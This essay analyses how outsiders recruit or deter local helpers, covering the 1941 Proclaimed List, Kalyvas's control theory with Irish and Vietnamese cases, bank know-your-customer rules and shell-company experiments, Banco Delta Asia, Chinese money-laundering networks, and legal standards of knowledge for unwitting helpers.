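A firm could get off the list by changing its behavior. In September 1941 the government added 300 names and removed 65. The Pittsburgh Press' *300 firms put on blacklist* (1941) reports that some of the 65 had taken "satisfactory corrective action" and that officials would keep watching them. Others may have been listed by mistake, since the official explanation covered only some of the removals. The list grew from 56 pages in its first edition to 163 in February 1942, and it still had 157 in December 1945, though Germany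 had surrendered in May.

Britain and the United States could punish a merchant in Chile or Argentina without controlling either country, as long as they supplied something he could not easily get elsewhere. By 1941 the war had cut Latin America off from most European goods and credit, so losing American business could ruin a trading house. Modern sanctions that work through banks depend on the same kind of leverage.

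### Why people help whoever controls the village

Guerrillas resisting an outside power have rarely been able to freeze collaborators' bank accounts, so they have usually threatened to kill collaborators instead. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that such threats depend on who controls the territory.

He divides a country at war into areas the government controls, areas the rebels control, and contested areas in between, where soldiers might come by day and guerrillas by night. Because guerrillas look like everyone else, armies struggle to find them. The CIA estimated that less than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with the enemy. Guerrillas similarly struggle to identify spies, so both sides need local people to give them names.

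People's behavior in these conditions is weak evidence of what they want. A farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The communists would then report that 90% of the villagers supported them, and the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted.

Kalyvas's central claim is that the more firmly one side controls an area, the more the people there will collaborate with it, whatever they thought of it before the war. The side in control can find and punish its opponents and protect its helpers from the other side, and it looks likely to win. After enough years, its army may be the only one a young man would think of joining.

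A small extension of Becker's model shows why control matters so much. Suppose the rebels kill informers with probability r, and the army punishes people who withhold information with probability a. If both penalties cost a villager F, and the army pays w for information, he informs when

w > (r − a) × F

If r is 20% and a is 5%, the army's payment has to be worth more than 15% of F. When F is death, few people would accept it. If a garrison then moves in, so that r falls to 5% and a rises to 20%, the same person will inform without payment, even though neither side has changed its penalty.

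Armies may win control because people already support them. Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other, but he points to cases where people's behavior differed from their sympathies. In Vietnam, forced evacuation turned many peasants against the government and brought communist sympathizers and some organizers into its refugee camps. Yet most refugees cooperated with the officials in charge, and the camps never became a serious security problem. The communists sometimes bombed the camps.

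Much of this evidence is anecdotal, but *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) tested the theory on the US military's regular security ratings of each hamlet. It found that the insurgents killed selectively mainly where they were dominant but not in full control. Where they were weaker, they would have had trouble finding and reaching their targets, and where they had full control, few opponents remained. A low death toll can therefore mean either that a threat has worked perfectly or that nobody can carry it out.

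### Ireland, 1919 to 1921

Informers had helped the British defeat Irish risings in 1798 and 1867, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was determined to stop them this time. It targeted the police first. Ó Ruairc's *Spies and informers beware!* describes how attacks closed many rural barracks, a boycott isolated the constables, and large numbers of Irish-born policemen resigned. The British then had to get more of their information from civilians.

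The IRA sent some suspects threatening notices, organized boycotts against others and drove some abroad. By Ó Ruairc's count, it killed 184 civilians as spies, 66 of them in County Cork. The Irish Story gives higher totals, 196 for the country and 78 for Cork. The IRA usually left the bodies in public with a label warning other informers.

The geography mostly fits Kalyvas's theory. The IRA killed almost no alleged spies in most of Ulster, where Britain had the most local support. In the Bandon Valley in west Cork, many Protestant farmers gave the British Army information. Patrols could not stay at a farm every night, and the army admitted that it was almost impossible to protect these farmers.

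It is harder to show that the killings stopped people from informing. British military intelligence did worse in the army division that covered Cork than in Dublin, where the IRA killed at least 13 alleged spies. Fear may explain the difference, but so may the loss of the rural police. In Clare the IRA killed 41 British troops and only three alleged spies, so it could fight effectively without killing many civilians. Cannady argues in a master's thesis that intimidation and assassination did more than any other tactic to bring Britain to negotiate. That is plausible only if they include attacks on police and soldiers, whose deaths mattered more to the British government than its informers' deaths.

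The IRA also spared some brokers who were useful to the British. It killed only three women and no clergymen, although it knew that several clergymen were gathering intelligence. Early in 1921 Maria Lyndsay told the army about an ambush at Dripsey in County Cork, and soldiers captured five IRA men. The IRA seized her and threatened to kill her if the British executed the men. When the British did so, the IRA shot her and buried her in secret, but it did not kill the priest who had helped her.

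Historians still disagree about how many victims were spies. Peter Hart argued that most of those killed in Cork were innocent and that the IRA often acted on prejudice against Protestants and former soldiers. Ó Ruairc replies that 72% of the victims nationwide were Catholic and only 23% Protestant. But Protestants were only about a tenth of the population in what became the Irish Free State, so they were still overrepresented. Some may have been more willing to inform because they were loyal to Britain, which would explain part of the overrepresentation but would not rule out prejudice. Former servicemen made up nearly half the dead. Their unemployment rate was 46%, which gave some of them a reason to take British money and gave the IRA a reason to suspect them.

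The IRA's rules required a brigade commander to approve each execution, but according to University College Cork's *Disappeared but still remembered*, junior officers often did not wait for approval. Florence O'Donoghue, the IRA's intelligence chief in Cork, said that without prisons there was "no alternative between execution and complete immunity" in doubtful cases. *An Cosantóir*, the magazine of Ireland's defense forces, quotes this remark and elsewhere concludes that most victims' guilt or innocence can no longer be established.

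### Vietnam

The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, killed on a much larger scale. They considered the government in Saigon an American puppet and its officials traitors, though the officials believed they were serving their own state.

*Vietcong Repression and Its Implications for the Future* (Hosmer, 1970) uses captured documents and American figures. It reports about 9,700 assassinations and 36,800 kidnappings from 1958 to 1965, and 18,031 assassinations and 25,907 kidnappings from 1966 to 1969. The 1966 to 1969 figures exclude February 1968, when the communists held Hue and killed perhaps 3,000 people in and around the city. They also exclude executions in areas under Viet Cong control, which Hosmer puts at several thousand a year or more.

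Only about 9% of the people killed or kidnapped from 1966 to 1969 were government officials or employees. The rest came from the general population. Some were suspected informers or relatives of officials, and the insurgents kidnapped many others to carry supplies and later released them.

The threat did change how officials behaved. According to Time's *Death at Prayers*, the Viet Cong killed or kidnapped more than 1,400 of South Vietnam's 37,000 local officials, or nearly 4%, in one year of the mid-1960s. At that rate, an official who served for five years had about an 18% chance of being killed or kidnapped. Near the town of An Khe, a Viet Cong unit reported that many hamlet officials had resigned and that others slept in the district town. Officials who were afraid to spend the night in their hamlets were of little use to the government, even if they kept their jobs.

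The Viet Cong also sent warnings and let officials choose between punishment and a pardon. To earn the pardon, an official might have to pass on secrets or even kill a colleague. Hosmer thinks this had some effect, because the communists were good at getting information from inside the government, but he could not measure how much.

Many people on the Viet Cong's lists survived because guards or soldiers protected them. One unit followed a man for eight months without getting a chance to kill him. During the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks of early 1968, assassination teams tried and failed to kill President Thieu and other leaders in Saigon.

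Killing brokers does not appear to have been decisive, because the government did not lose ground as the killings increased. Reported assassinations in 1968 and 1969 were more than three times as high as in 1966, although better record-keeping explains part of the rise. Yet *Implementing the Village System* describes Saigon's hold on the countryside as much more secure after the 1968 offensives than before. Its hold was stronger because government forces were present more often and the insurgents had lost many of their own people, not because villagers had become enthusiastic about the government.

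### When the outsider goes home

South Vietnam lost the war in 1975 to a conventional North Vietnamese army, two years after the last American combat troops left. The assassinations had weakened the state in the villages, but the American withdrawal and North Vietnam's tanks were more direct causes of its defeat.

France's war in Algeria shows that an outsider can have plenty of local help and still give up. Kalyvas cites the historian Alistair Horne's finding that at every point from 1954 to 1962, more Algerians were fighting for the French than for the main independence army. France left anyway because the war had become too costly and divisive at home.

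In Afghanistan, fighters changed sides quickly when control of the country changed. After the United States backed the Taliban's opponents in 2001, one Taliban defector said, "I am joining the Northern Alliance because they are stronger now." The Taliban then spent almost twenty years killing and threatening interpreters, officials and police officers. Nobody has counted these killings as carefully as historians have counted those in Ireland. The Taliban's attacks and threats made it more dangerous to work for the government or foreign troops, but both kept finding recruits, partly because the jobs paid well by local standards. The United States also offered interpreters special visas that could get them out of the Taliban's reach, though many waited years for one.

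In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan. By the summer of 2021 Afghan units were surrendering, often with little fighting and in return for promises of safety, and the Taliban entered Kabul on August 15. The earlier killings and the withdrawal probably combined to cause these surrenders. The killings had shown what the Taliban did to its enemies, and the withdrawal meant it could soon reach nearly all of them. But twenty years of killings had not emptied the government's ranks while foreign forces supported it.

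### Mistakes and revenge

A threat also needs to leave obedient people alone. If e is the chance that someone who has not helped the outsider gets punished anyway, helping adds only p − e to the risk, and a broker refuses when

(p − e) × F > w

In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $50,000 penalty made a broker turn down $500. If people who refuse also face a 1.2% chance of the same penalty, refusing reduces the expected loss by only $400, so the broker takes the $500. If e reaches p, refusing offers no protection, and a villager may be safer joining whichever side will arm him.

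This is one reason why punishing whole communities tends to fail. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armies do it because finding the guilty takes a lot of resources. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas found that American bombing of populated areas shifted control toward the Viet Cong.

Even groups that chose their victims one by one made many mistakes. A Viet Cong security office in one province reported that 198 people had died in its custody from 1964 to 1966. It admitted that 16 of these killings (8%) were errors and that another 20 lacked orders from higher headquarters. The real share of innocent victims was surely higher, because the Viet Cong could treat a visit to a relative in government service as spying. Few of the accused got an open trial. In Ca Mau Province in 1965, a public court sentenced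 only 11 of the 63 people condemned to death.

Fear of informers could also lead a movement to kill its own people. Patrick Larmour, an IRA volunteer from Monaghan, told his officers that he had broken under British questioning, and they shot him. This gave the next prisoner who broke a reason to hide what he had revealed. In the Philippines, communist rebels killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 on suspicion of informing.

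The penalties were most likely to work where the people making the threats could keep coming back, usually identified the right person and offered helpers a way out. The Viet Cong's pardons and the American removals from the Proclaimed List both gave helpers something to gain by stopping. Without such an offer, punishment could tie helpers to the outsider, as it had tied the Totonacs to Cortés. Guatemala's army relied on this effect in its war against leftist guerrillas. It armed its village militiamen only after they and the guerrillas had killed enough of each other that the army no longer expected the militiamen to give the guerrillas their weapons.

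Relatives also took revenge. Tuong, the official in Time's story, was attending a Buddhist prayer meeting at his aunt's house when two Viet Cong burst in and shot him, his aunt and two priests. The gunmen escaped, but Tuong's nephew ran next door with a knife and killed the neighbor who had let them stay the night.

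## Identity checks at banks, 1970 to 2026: how they work and how much they stop

The wartime blacklists named merchants whom traders had to refuse, but a listed merchant could carry on under a cousin's name. A bank can unknowingly act as a broker for a drug cartel or a sanctioned government by giving it an account and moving its money. Punishing only the banks that knowingly help would miss many of these cases, so since 1970 governments have increasingly required banks to find out who their customers are, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

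### From cash reports to customer checks

The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers' accounts and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, point out that the threshold has never changed, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 today. Bankers and civil-liberties lawyers challenged the act, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

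In 1986, during the war on drugs, Congress made money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money) a federal crime. It also banned customers from splitting up transactions to avoid having them reported. The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, at first mainly to fight drug money. It has since persuaded nearly every country to adopt laws against laundering. Congress realized that watching banks could push dirty money into other businesses, so in 1994 it required money-transfer firms to register. Judge and Kashyap think the government still supervises those firms much less effectively than banks.

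Banks had resisted a general duty to investigate their customers, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress imposed one through the USA PATRIOT Act with little opposition. The act also required banks to look for terrorist funds, which, unlike drug money, may come from an honest salary and be meant for a future crime. In 2016 the US Treasury added a rule requiring banks to identify the people who own or control many of their corporate customers.

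### Opening an account

When someone opens an account for a company at an American bank, the bank asks for that person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. It also asks for papers showing that the company exists.

Those papers may not show who profits from the company, so the bank asks for its beneficial owners, the real people who own or control it. The 2016 rule covers anyone with a stake of at least 25% and one person who runs the business. If one sister owns 70% and the other 30%, the bank must identify both. It then compares their names with the government's sanctions lists. Many people share a name with someone on a list, so a clerk may have to compare birth dates and addresses to rule out a match.

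The bank also asks what business the company expects to do. If the sisters predict $20,000 a month from furniture shops and then deposit $400,000 in cash in a week, the bank's software should flag it. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a warehouse sale. If the analyst finds none, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The law forbids the bank to tell the sisters about the report. The bank can keep the account open or close it, and the report does not itself freeze any money.

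Most of these steps depend on the bank having the right names. Checking the sisters' names against a sanctions list achieves nothing if they are fronts for someone else.

### The shell-company experiment

A shell company does no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. Firms called corporate service providers set one up for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. FATF's standards require that shell companies be traceable to their real owners. Sharman (2014) cites a review of 213 cases of high-level corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, less often, trusts.

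Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers followed the standards in *Global Shell Games*. They posed as 21 consultants who each wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They asked what it would cost and, if a reply did not mention identity documents, asked about those too.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,146 approaches to providers in the first round, in 2010 and 2011. Providers ignored 4,365 of them and refused 747. They asked for photo identification in 1,418 cases, and for a certified copy in about half of those. In the other 616, they offered a company without asking for any identification. That was 22% of all replies, and 30% of replies from providers willing to do business.

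A customer would need to approach about 11 providers, on average, to get an untraceable company. The average was more than 25 in tax havens and about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. American providers seldom answered, but over 40% of those that answered required no identification.

These averages give a q of about 9% worldwide and 4% offshore in the earlier formula for finding a helper. With 50 independent approaches, the chance of getting at least one untraceable company is about 99% at the worldwide rate and 87% at the offshore rate. Emails cost almost nothing, so even the stricter offshore providers would not have stopped a customer who kept sending them.

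The researchers also randomly varied the emails. The basic version came from a citizen of a rich country with little corruption. Other versions came from an official buyer in a corrupt country, or from someone who worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia and held the passport of a country associated with terrorism. Some mentioned FATF's rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Zimmerman) reports that providers outside the United States offered a company without identification in 8.7% of basic approaches and 8.9% of those suggesting corruption. The figure fell to 5.4% when the customer looked like a suspected terrorist, and more providers did not reply. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering extra money reduced compliance but also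 reduced offers without identification, to 6.0%, so the money does not seem to have made an anonymous company easier to get.

Citing FATF's rules made no significant difference. When the email falsely claimed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced the identification rules, American providers' offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. This fits Nagin's research on deterrence, since an American provider could more easily imagine being investigated by the IRS than by FATF.

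The researchers collected offers but did not buy the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents before completing a sale. In a second round, in 2020 and 2021, offers that required no identification rose slightly to 10% of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so these differences may not reflect a real change in behavior, but there is no sign of the improvement that a decade of new rules should have brought.

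The team then used 12 real shell companies to ask 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and unanswered emails. Otherwise, banks hardly distinguished risky customers from safe ones, according to *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024). They were also no keener on a company that claimed $30 million in yearly revenue than on one that claimed $500,000. The researchers suspect that banks follow routines instead of weighing each customer's risks and rewards. If so, higher fines for careless decisions may have little effect on the clerk who handles the email.

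### Registers of owners

Some governments responded to anonymous companies by creating registers of their owners. Britain's was public, but nobody checked the entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found one owner listed as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities.

The United States, by contrast, has dropped most of its requirement that companies report their owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, which would keep the names in a private database for law enforcement and national security agencies. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against American companies or their owners. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already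 submitted. The requirement now applies mainly to foreign companies that register to do business in a US state, and they need not report their American owners.

National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling this "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". The paperwork was a burden, and people willing to break the law could have lied on the form, as they had in Britain. But prosecutors could have charged them for lying, and honest entries would have helped investigators connect companies to each other.

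The act remains law. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes that a future administration could require the reports again. American companies can keep their owners' names out of the federal database, but their banks still have to ask for them under a separate 2016 rule, which the exemption left in place.

### How much criminal money do the checks catch?

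In one of the harshest assessments, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol concludes that the system has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. He calculated this figure by dividing the roughly $3 billion that authorities intercept each year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, according to a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Businesses spend about $300 billion a year on compliance, 100 times what authorities recover. Judge and Kashyap cite two older estimates of the share intercepted, 0.2% from a United Nations office in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol in 2016.

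Nobody knows how much money criminals make. Ferwerda says estimates of laundering have relied heavily on expert judgment, including one survey that only 10% of the experts answered. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated. Still, the $3 billion would reach 10% of criminals' real income only if that income were a hundredth of his estimate.

A more serious objection is that seizures are a poor measure of prevention, since a system that deterred every launderer would seize nothing. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023) argues that the checks can also make crime more expensive when the authorities seize nothing. Its evidence comes from *Cash and carry* (Soudijn and Reuter, 2016), which studied the seized financial records of smugglers carrying cocaine money from the Netherlands to Colombia. The smugglers swapped small bills for 500-euro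 notes and hired couriers to fly with about €300,000 at a time. This cost 10% to 15% of the money, or €30,000 to €45,000 a trip. Moneyness estimates that a bank transfer would cost around 0.5%, or €1,500.

The accounts came from only six police investigations and cannot show whether the expense led anyone to sell less cocaine. In *Money Laundering* (2006), Levi and Reuter found only anecdotal evidence of how the controls affected laundering prices or people's willingness to commit crimes.

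Investigators use the reports that banks send them. The IRS reported in 2023 that more than 83% of the criminal cases it had recommended for prosecution over three years involved a main suspect who appeared in a related bank filing. But banks and other firms file so many reports that some of those suspects would have appeared in them even if the reports had played no part in catching them. Firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from about 60,000 in 1996, and they also file many cash reports.

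Pol's figure is probably about right for the share of criminal money that governments seize. It is much weaker evidence of how much crime the checks prevent, which nobody has measured well.

### Why finance has chokepoints

An outsider can choose from thousands of banks and company agents, and needs only one careless provider. But the banks themselves depend on far fewer institutions. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why in *Weaponized Interdependence*. A bank that joins a payment network wants to reach as many other banks as possible, so it picks the network most of them already use. That makes the network more attractive to the next bank, and over time a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic.

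*Weaponized Plumbing*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how private bankers built international payment systems partly to escape governments. But a payment system's hub has to be located somewhere, and the government there can use it. That government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut someone off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

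Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT's data after 2001 to find groups funding terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. The two uses conflict somewhat, because the government can no longer watch a bank's messages once the bank has left the network.

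Dollar payments also pass through hubs. To send dollars abroad, a foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account, or the help of another foreign bank that has one. The United States can therefore put pressure on a banker in Asia much as it did on Chilean merchants in 1941. The theory also explains why other governments cannot easily copy the tactic. They would need authority over a hub and laws that let them use it.

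### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" under the PATRIOT Act. The Treasury alleged that the bank had agreed to put counterfeit currency into circulation for North Korean clients. It had also served a front company that smuggled counterfeit tobacco.

Macau's authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts holding $24 million. That was a small sum even for North Korea, but other banks began turning away North Korean customers with legal business, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. They began well before the formal penalty, which came in March 2007, when the Treasury finalized a rule barring American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia.

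Becker's model helps explain why other banks were cautious. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from North Korean clients and $500 million from business that needs dollars. A 0.2% chance of losing the dollar business is enough to cancel the gain. Each of the other banks could see what had happened to Banco Delta Asia and had little to lose by dropping North Korea, so the Treasury did not have to investigate them.

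The measure had worked by frightening banks, and that effect was hard to reverse. In early 2007 the United States agreed to let North Korea have its money back as part of negotiations over its nuclear program, but banks were afraid to transfer it. The Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia* reports that in May an American bank, Wachovia, was considering a State Department request to make the transfer. The money finally moved in June through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank.

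The pressure made banking harder for North Korea and probably gave the United States something to bargain with, but it did not stop the nuclear program. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, while the accounts were still frozen. It also looked for alternatives. By December 2005, FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services* (2005) was warning American banks that North Korea might be seeking services elsewhere.

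### Money that never crosses the border

Mexican drug cartels found another way around the banks by using Chinese money-laundering networks. In 2010 Mexico limited cash deposits of US dollars, generally to $4,000 a month for an individual, to stop cartels from banking their American earnings. China lets its citizens convert only about $50,000 worth of yuan a year. FinCEN (2025) describes how these two restrictions created business for the networks.

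The cartel hands over dollars in the United States, and the network's partners in Mexico pay it in pesos. The network then sells the dollars to Chinese people who want more foreign currency than their government allows. The buyers pay by transferring yuan between accounts in China. The dollars can stay in the United States and the yuan in China, so neither country's authorities see an international transfer.

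The Chinese buyers pay well for the dollars, so the networks can charge cartels less than other launderers do. China's currency controls therefore helped to pay for getting around Mexico's controls. This weakens the argument that controls make crime expensive. The Dutch smugglers' high costs may show what it costs to evade controls before someone finds a better way around them.

The networks still need American banks because Chinese buyers often want money in an account rather than cash. The networks hire people to make the deposits, including Chinese students whose visas restrict their other work. Some of them do not understand that they are breaking the law. From 2020 to 2024, banks and other financial firms filed 137,153 reports on suspected activity by the networks, covering about $312 billion in transactions, according to Cohen Milstein's *FinCEN Issues New Advisories* (2025). The total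 does not show how many of these transactions the banks stopped.

### What lawful customers lose

Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching dirty money, protecting civil liberties and letting everyone have a bank account. Stricter checks mean more surveillance, more rejected customers, or both. They believe the present system is so wasteful that it could improve on all three counts before a gain on one required a loss on another.

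Banks turn away some lawful customers partly because checking a customer can cost more than the customer is worth. If a bank expects to earn $300 a year from an account and a proper review costs $500, it saves money by refusing the customer. Similarly, banks in the experiment tended to accept or reject some of the riskier companies outright, although the rules are meant to make banks examine such companies more closely.

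Identity checks do the most harm to people whose honest business looks risky. In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Many Somalis abroad used Dahabshiil to send money to their families, who had few other ways to receive it because Somalia had hardly any working banks. When banks drop such firms, senders may turn to informal dealers, which makes those dealers' criminal customers harder to spot among the honest ones.

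A customer whose account is closed may never learn why, because the bank cannot reveal that it has filed a report. This secrecy keeps a launderer from moving the money before the police arrive, but it also leaves an innocent customer unable to correct a mistake.

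## Helpers who do not know whom they serve, and what the law requires them to know

A bank has staff and databases to find out whom it serves, but someone hired for a morning's work usually has only the word of whoever is paying. On February 13, 2017, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He died within hours. The two women said they had thought it was a harmless prank for a television show.

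Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, along with four North Koreans who had left the country that same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Last defendant charged in airport killing of Kim Jong Un's brother is released* (2019) recounts how the cases ended. In August 2018 a judge found enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" and told the women to present their defense. In March 2019, after heavy lobbying by Indonesia, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah. They gave no reason, and she was not acquitted, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. They refused to drop Huong's murder charge, but later let her plead guilty to "causing hurt by dangerous weapons" instead. She was sentenced to 40 months, counted from her arrest, and flew home that May.

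No court settled what the women knew. Cameras filmed Huong washing her hands afterward, but she might have done so because she knew the liquid was dangerous or because it was unpleasant. Murder carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia at the time. If the women were telling the truth, that penalty could not have deterred them, because they thought they were playing a prank. It could have deterred the men who knew what the liquid was, but they had arranged to leave by plane.

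### Cutouts and degrees of ignorance

A cutout is a go-between who hides the principal from the person doing the work. Cutouts make helpers easier to recruit, because someone who thinks a job is innocent is less likely to refuse it. They also limit the damage from an arrest, since the helper can tell the police little about the principal.

A helper can be ignorant of the harm, the principal, or both. A man paid to burn down a warehouse knows he is committing a crime even if he does not know that a foreign government is paying for it, so the ordinary penalty for arson may deter him. A woman who finds a flat for an embassy official knows whom she is helping but may not realize he wants it for spying. Renting a flat is legal, so only a law about helping foreign spies could apply to her.

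Ignorance also comes in degrees. Imagine a courier with a sealed package. If the recruiter has told him it is for a foreign intelligence service, he knows. If the pay is $500 and that seems far too much for a short drive, he may suspect. If he suspects and asks the recruiter never to mention the contents, he is trying not to find out. And if he works for a real delivery firm at the usual rate, he probably has no way to know.

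English law has long held that a person who commits a crime through an unknowing helper is guilty of it, and that the helper is not. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains this innocent-agent doctrine with the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, and his wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

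The doctrine puts the blame on the right person, but it is little use when that person is abroad. An organizer can also use it to plan a crime. Krook describes a terrorist attack split into errands such as buying fertilizer, buying a backpack, renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and someone who did only one would probably have committed no crime.

### How much a helper must have known

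The laws that apply to helpers differ widely in what the government must prove, and American sanctions law requires the least. *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide from the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, explains that Americans can often face civil penalties even if they neither knew nor had reason to know they were breaking the rules. This is called strict liability. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions law was $377,700 per violation.

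Between 2012 and 2017, the cosmetics company e.l.f. imported 156 shipments of false eyelash kits, worth $4.4 million, from two Chinese suppliers. About 80% of the kits contained materials from North Korea. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for January 31, 2019* (2019), the company's inspectors had checked quality but missed the materials' origin, and its staff do not appear to have known. The company still paid $996,080, or 22.5% of the shipments' value. The maximum penalty was $40.8 million, but the company had reported itself.

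Britain adopted a similar rule for civil penalties on June 15, 2022. Until then, the Treasury's sanctions office had to prove that someone knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching financial sanctions. HSF Kramer's *Strict liability test for sanctions breaches come into force* (2022) put the maximum fine at £1 million or half the value of the breach. As the office's director, Thomson (2022) stressed in *New enforcement powers* that it would still consider what people knew when judging how serious a breach was. The test for criminal charges did not change.

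In December 2023 President Biden extended the idea to foreign banks. His order allowed the Treasury to sanction a bank for handling significant transactions involving Russia's military industry, without having to prove that the bank knew what they were for. A bank in Istanbul could lose its access to dollars over a payment for machine parts, even if the buyer had claimed to make furniture.

British law on funding terrorism requires a little more. Sally Lane and John Letts sent money to their son, who had gone to territory held by the Islamic State. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a jury could convict them if they had reasonable cause to suspect that the money might be used for terrorism, even if they did not suspect it. A jury convicted them the next year over a transfer of £223.

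Britain's *National Security Act 2023* requires more than suspicion for a conviction. For many of its offenses, prosecutors must show that the defendant was acting for a foreign power and either knew it or, "having regard to other matters known to them ought reasonably to know" it. Section 3, *Assisting a foreign intelligence service*, applies the same test to people whose conduct is likely to help foreign spies.

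Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of the act, worries about this wording in *The National Security Act in 2024*. He imagines a man whose foreign business contact asks him to get binoculars for birdwatching near a military airfield. Most people would wonder about the airfield, but this man suspects nothing. The government's factsheet *Journalistic freedoms* promises that the act will not catch people who acted unwittingly. Hall doubts that the wording keeps that promise, because it is hard to read "reasonably" without asking what a sensible person would have realized. He expects naive defendants to depend largely on prosecutors' discretion and on what juries are likely to think of them.

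American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", but the Supreme Court found that too weak, according to National Law Review's *Turning blind eye to critical facts leads to induced infringement*. A courier who feels uneasy but doesn't ask questions would probably not meet the Supreme Court's test.

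The US law against giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations applies only if the helper knows that the group is on the government's list or engages in terrorism. Willful blindness can usually satisfy this requirement, and the helper does not have to want the terrorism to succeed. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the law from activists who wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group to settle disputes peacefully.

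The US Supreme Court ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that knowing a terrorist group used their sites did not make companies liable for aiding its attack. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group recruit and raise money on their sites. The statute covered anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reports that the justices unanimously read this to mean conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the companies did not meet this standard merely because the group used their sites and they did little to stop it.

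### What proof of knowledge does to a penalty

In the earlier example, a broker refused $500 because a 2% chance of a $50,000 penalty made the expected penalty $1,000. If prosecutors must also prove that the broker knew whom the work served, and can do so in only one case in ten, the chance of punishment falls to 0.2% and the expected penalty to $100, so the broker takes the job. To deter the broker again, the government would have to prove knowledge in more than half of cases or raise the penalty above $250,000.

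Under strict liability, a broker who knows she is serving an outsider again expects to lose $1,000. The rule has much less effect on a broker who only suspects it. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the job serves an outsider, she expects to lose 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, and she accepts the job. A broker with no suspicion expects to lose nothing.

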